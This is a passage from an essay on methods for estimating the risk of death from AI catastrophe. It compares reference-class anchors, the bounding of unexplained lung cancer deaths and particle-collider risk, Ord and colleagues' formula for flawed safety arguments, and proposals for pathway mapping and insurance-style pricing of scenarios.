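This follows from a standard statistical starting assumption that extinction and survival are equally likely before any evidence. The estimate depends on how many past inventions the analyst thinks would have looked threatening. Nine inventions give 5%, and 81 give 0.6% (own calculation). Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate as something like an upper bound, because it ignores all other evidence, including humanity's long survival.

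He trusts the remaining two classes least. AI systems have caused so few recorded deaths that no statistical curve fits the data well, and the estimate depends on which curve he extends to eight billion deaths. Data on product defects are plentiful, but he has to decide which defects resemble a catastrophe. The 58.5% is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and most recalls involve no deaths.

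Across all the classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is about 4% over 50 years and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of the world's resources AI would come to control, and those averages are 16% and 26%. These last two figures are not estimates of deaths, because people can lose control of resources and survive.

Critics of such exercises complain that each side picks the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to defend a high or low estimate. He presents his figures as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust them.

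### What makes an anchor suitable

One test of an anchor is whether new evidence about it would change a reasonable person's estimate of AI risk. Better data on volcanoes would not, so there is little point in scaling from volcanic risk. Nuclear war partly passes the test. Some tournament participants thought that people on islands or in isolated tribes would survive even the worst nuclear war, and the sceptics argued much the same about AI, so evidence about survival in such places would be relevant to both risks. Biological risk is the best anchor where AI acts by making biological attacks easier, because the two risks then share causes.

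The anchor must also involve the same death toll as the AI estimate. Wars and natural pandemics that killed a million people are well documented, but none has killed eight billion. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction from any cause would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so every estimate of it is deeply uncertain. An analyst estimating extinction risk therefore loses most of the evidence that made the anchor attractive.

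Finally, the anchor should not depend on forecasts about AI. One of Samotsvety's forecasters thought there was a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. He put the chance of a war with over a million deaths at 60% if it arrived and 25% if it didn't, which makes 39% overall. An estimate of the risk from AI, apparently from the same forecaster, was 40%, so his ratio of AI to war is about 1. Multiplying the 21.5% from historical wars by that ratio gives 22%, little more than half his AI forecast (own calculation). Much of his war forecast depends on AI, which played no part in the historical wars.

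The tournament's nuclear forecasts have the same problem to some degree, because many participants near the median had considered nuclear wars that AI might cause. Differing definitions add to the problem. In a comment on *How bad could a war get?*, its author explained that he meant the risk left after excluding AI, biological and nuclear weapons, whereas Samotsvety counted an AI-designed weapon used in a world war under AI, biological weapons and war at once.

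An anchor that shares more causes with AI risk is less independent of AI forecasts, because estimating a danger that AI contributes to requires expectations about AI. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking forecasters to estimate the anchor assuming that advanced AI does not arrive. The forecaster above puts that anchor at 25%, which makes his ratio of AI risk to war risk 1.6 (own calculation). Multiplying the historical 21.5% by this ratio gives 34%, much closer to the 40% he believed.

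## Bounds in other fields: unexplained lung cancer and particle colliders

Changing the anchor cannot turn a scaled AI figure into an upper bound, because the scaling factor is still a best guess. Risk analysts have set upper bounds on the number of lung cancer deaths from poorly studied causes, and physicists have done the same for the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. Neither group could measure the risk directly, but both had evidence that is not available for AI.

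### Subtracting known causes from a known total

Projections for 2003 put lung cancer deaths in the United States at 157,200. Smoking causes most of these deaths. Asbestos and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, cause some of the others. Diesel exhaust, arsenic, soot and other pollutants may contribute too, but the evidence is limited. When researchers estimate each cause separately, the estimates can add up to more deaths than occurred.

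Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004), in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, avoided this by starting from the total number of deaths. They gave each well-studied cause a low and a high share of the deaths and worked out what share could be left for all other causes. The low share counts deaths due to that cause alone, and the high share counts every death in which it may have played a part. The table uses the figures in their manuscript, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*.

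| Cause | Lowest share of deaths | Highest share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, including second-hand smoke | 70% | 95% |
| Radon in homes | 2% | 21% |
| Asbestos | 1% | 5% |
| None (spontaneous cancers) | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All other causes (the result) | 0% | 3.2% |

Ha-Duong and colleagues advise re-examining the assumptions of any study that attributes more than about 3% of lung cancer deaths, or 4,716 a year, to some other pollutant. Their example, a projection that diesel exhaust causes 1,787 cancers a year, falls below this limit.

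The bound on unexplained lung cancer uses an estimate of asbestos deaths that came from scaling. Nobody counts lung cancers caused by asbestos, but death certificates record mesothelioma, which asbestos causes in most cases. Among more than 600,000 people who had sued over asbestos, 7% had lung cancer and 3% had mesothelioma. Multiplying the 2,384 mesothelioma deaths in 2000 by 7/3 gives about 5,560 lung cancer deaths, or 3.5% of all lung cancer deaths that year. The starting figure is a count, and the same exposure causes both diseases. A separate study of 17,800 insulation workers found a ratio of 2.77, close to 7/3, whereas no scaling factor for AI has passed a similar check.

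### How firm is the 3.2%?

Simple subtraction gives a much weaker limit. Taking the lowest shares of the known causes and the spontaneous cancers from 100% leaves at most 25.7% for the other causes, or about 40,000 deaths a year (own calculation).

The tighter figure of 3.2% depends on a rule for handling overlap between causes. Ha-Duong and colleagues choose the division of deaths that leaves the most doubt about which cause was responsible. In practice, this assigns as many deaths as possible to pairs of causes. If the high shares for radon and asbestos are reached in this way, 19% of deaths involve smoking and radon together and 4% involve smoking and asbestos. Subtracting these as well leaves 2.7%, close to the published result (own calculation). The rule is meant to express ignorance, but it reduces the share left for unknown causes by almost nine-tenths. The diesel projection would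 be within either limit.

In *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* (2004), a commentary published with the study, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland rejects the method. He asks why the lowest share for smoking is 70% and not 67% or 75%, and suspects that 70% was chosen simply because it is a round number. The choice matters because, with simple subtraction, those alternatives change the limit from 25.7% to 28.7% or 20.7% (own calculation). He also points out that if another study puts the unknown causes above 3.2%, the bound may be wrong rather than that study. He would prefer a full probability distribution for every uncertain input.

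*Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis* (Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan, 2004) replies that the method is for cases where the data cannot support a full analysis. It defines a bound as the highest or lowest value an expert believes possible, not the end of a confidence interval. It says the earlier numbers only illustrated the method, and that experts interviewed since then gave different ones. It also simplifies the calculation so that the rule about overlap is no longer needed.

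Greenland is right that 3.2% is too precise, but his objections are weaker against the basic idea of subtraction. Subtraction gives a true upper bound on the unknown part if the measured total must include that part, each amount subtracted is a lower limit rather than a best guess, and no deaths are subtracted twice.

### Why AI has no total to subtract from

One year's lung cancer deaths are a good guide to the next year's because the causes change slowly, but there has been no AI catastrophe to extrapolate from. The number of people who died last year from all causes limits how many people AI can have killed last year, but the only certain limit on how many it could kill in 2040 is the whole population.

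If the total risk is forecast rather than measured, it can only be used to check whether forecasts are consistent. The Metaculus users who thought AI was more likely to kill 95% of humanity than all causes combined, including AI, failed this check. At least one of their two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which, and the forecast of the total could be the less accurate one.

Years without a catastrophe also put an upper limit on AI risk, but a very loose one. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and has a 0.12% chance of happening each year, Clancy's lowest break-even value. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 2,500 years without a catastrophe (own calculation), and the annual risk would have to stay constant throughout.

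### Colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists have bounded the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it could produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. But cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many at higher energies. The Moon and the stars are still there, so such collisions must be very unlikely to destroy them. An influential analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

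Cosmic rays provide the bound on collider risk, as the death count does in the lung cancer study. The collider was new, but cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions a vast number of times. Nobody knows of another planet where advanced AI has been built, so there is no similar record to count for AI.

Even this bound rested on a flawed argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even in a universe where such disasters are common, every observer lives on a planet that has escaped so far. The experts who vouched for RHIC missed this serious gap. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it. They corrected for it and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

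### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues conclude that a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument seems to have only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand.

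| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Argument flawed | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and practically all of it comes from the second row. Lowering the reported risk further would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have published no odds for a black hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but that one mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with a reported risk that low, the total would still be one in a million if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw stayed the same.

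A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give. The argument about strange matter takes around 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about a 0.3% chance of error overall. The error can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

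Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from a tolerable risk. If the LHC destroyed the Earth, 6.5 billion people would die, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of disaster of about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low, and wanted more analysis before anyone treated the safety report as final.

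One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That is a fair answer for pencils, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of disaster if a safety argument fails. Few people would claim to know that chance, and the formula's result depends almost entirely on it.

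Independent arguments can reduce the problem. The LHC's safety analysis first argues that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, it argues, they still could not shed their electric charge, as they would have to do to be dangerous. If they could, it shows that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. The safety conclusion would be wrong only if all three arguments failed. Scaling AI risk from both nuclear war and pandemics does not give the same protection if both ratios use the same AI forecast, because an error in that forecast affects both results.

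### The formula applied to a scaled AI figure

For a scaled estimate, let *f* be the chance that the proportional assumption fails badly enough to matter for the decision. (It is never exactly true, and the tournament's own ratios vary with severity and date.) The formula becomes:

**AI risk = (1 − *f*) × scaled figure + *f* × AI risk if proportionality fails**

The superforecasters' scaled figure with a zero baseline was 0.017% a year. Suppose *f*, the chance that scaling is the wrong method, is 25%, and AI risk in that case is 0.065%, the figure from converting the AI experts' forecasts directly. The case in which scaling works then contributes 0.013% and the case in which it fails contributes 0.016%, for a total of 0.029% (own calculation). More than half of the estimate comes from the case in which scaling fails.

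But 0.029% is far below 0.12%, so the failed case can exceed the product without changing the decision. The next table shows how high AI risk would have to be in that case for AI and engineered pandemics together to reach 0.12%. The last column converts each yearly risk into a chance of dying over 77 years (own calculation).

| Chance that proportionality fails | AI risk needed in that case, per year | The same risk over 77 years |
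|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03% | 55% |
| 25% | 0.42% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.22% | 16% |

Someone 90% confident in the proportional assumption would have to think death from AI very likely before the superforecasters' result changed. At 50% confidence, a 16% chance of dying from AI would be enough, which is within the 10–25% range that heads of AI companies have given for catastrophe.

Allowing for failure can also lower an estimate. The experts' total was 0.177% a year, including 0.138% from AI. If *f* is 50% and AI risk in the failed case is 0.02%, the total falls to just under 0.12% (own calculation). Ord and colleagues accept that allowing for error can raise or lower an estimate. It raises the risk in their examples only because almost any alternative is higher than one in a billion.

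They also say that the correction hardly matters for larger probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, describes the claimed probabilities of AI disaster as "very far from tiny". A small chance of error matters for a collider because the calculated risk is minute. The correction also matters for a scaled AI estimate, even though the estimate isn't minute, because its chance of error is so large.

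The formula can't make the scaled figure reliable, because the second term requires an estimate of AI risk that does not depend on proportionality. An analyst who has a good independent estimate could use it directly instead of scaling.

### Mapping pathways and pricing scenarios

Two 2025 proposals start from the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, so they need no anchor. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws causal maps for six dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each map leads from a hazard through an event to the harm. In the biological map, a developer releases an AI tool for designing organisms, a malicious person uses it to make a pathogen and then releases the pathogen, and people die. The map also shows where someone could intervene, for instance by limiting the tool or preparing for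 a pandemic.

To turn such a map into an annual mortality risk, an analyst needs a probability for each step, given the steps before it, and a death toll at the end. Chin deliberately assigns neither, and he says that each map shows only one scenario among many. Even with perfect numbers, the sum over a few pathways would be a lower bound at best, because the unlisted pathways add to the risk. For an upper bound, the analyst would have to show that the list is complete or put an upper limit on the risk from the missing pathways.

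Estimates that break a risk into the same steps can still differ widely. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) describes two estimates of the chance that research on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would escape, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million. Every source in the review that put a number on the danger from AI relied on subjective opinion.

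The other proposal, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), would have teams of writers produce detailed accounts of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process, and decision-makers would combine the results. The accounts need to be detailed because an underwriter cannot price "an AI disaster" but may be able to price a particular failure in a particular place.

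The proposed precedent is terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, time and wind direction. The request shows that insurers can be made to think about events that have never happened, but it covered only insured losses and not the probability of an attack. Insured losses are a poor guide to deaths, and no insurer could pay a claim for extinction.

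Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group, and they use a mathematical model to show how this can improve on estimates based only on past events. But underwriters can't price a scenario until someone has written it, so the total again omits an unknown amount.

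Neither proposal has produced a tested figure for AI deaths. Chin offers no figure, and Carpenter and colleagues describe a system that institutions would first have to build. A partial test might be possible later. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of rare disasters also predicts smaller, more common ones, so underwriters could compare their estimates with the losses from ordinary AI accidents. But the dispute over the deadliest wars showed that two people can agree on every recorded event and still disagree by a factor of billions about the probability of an event that kills everybody.
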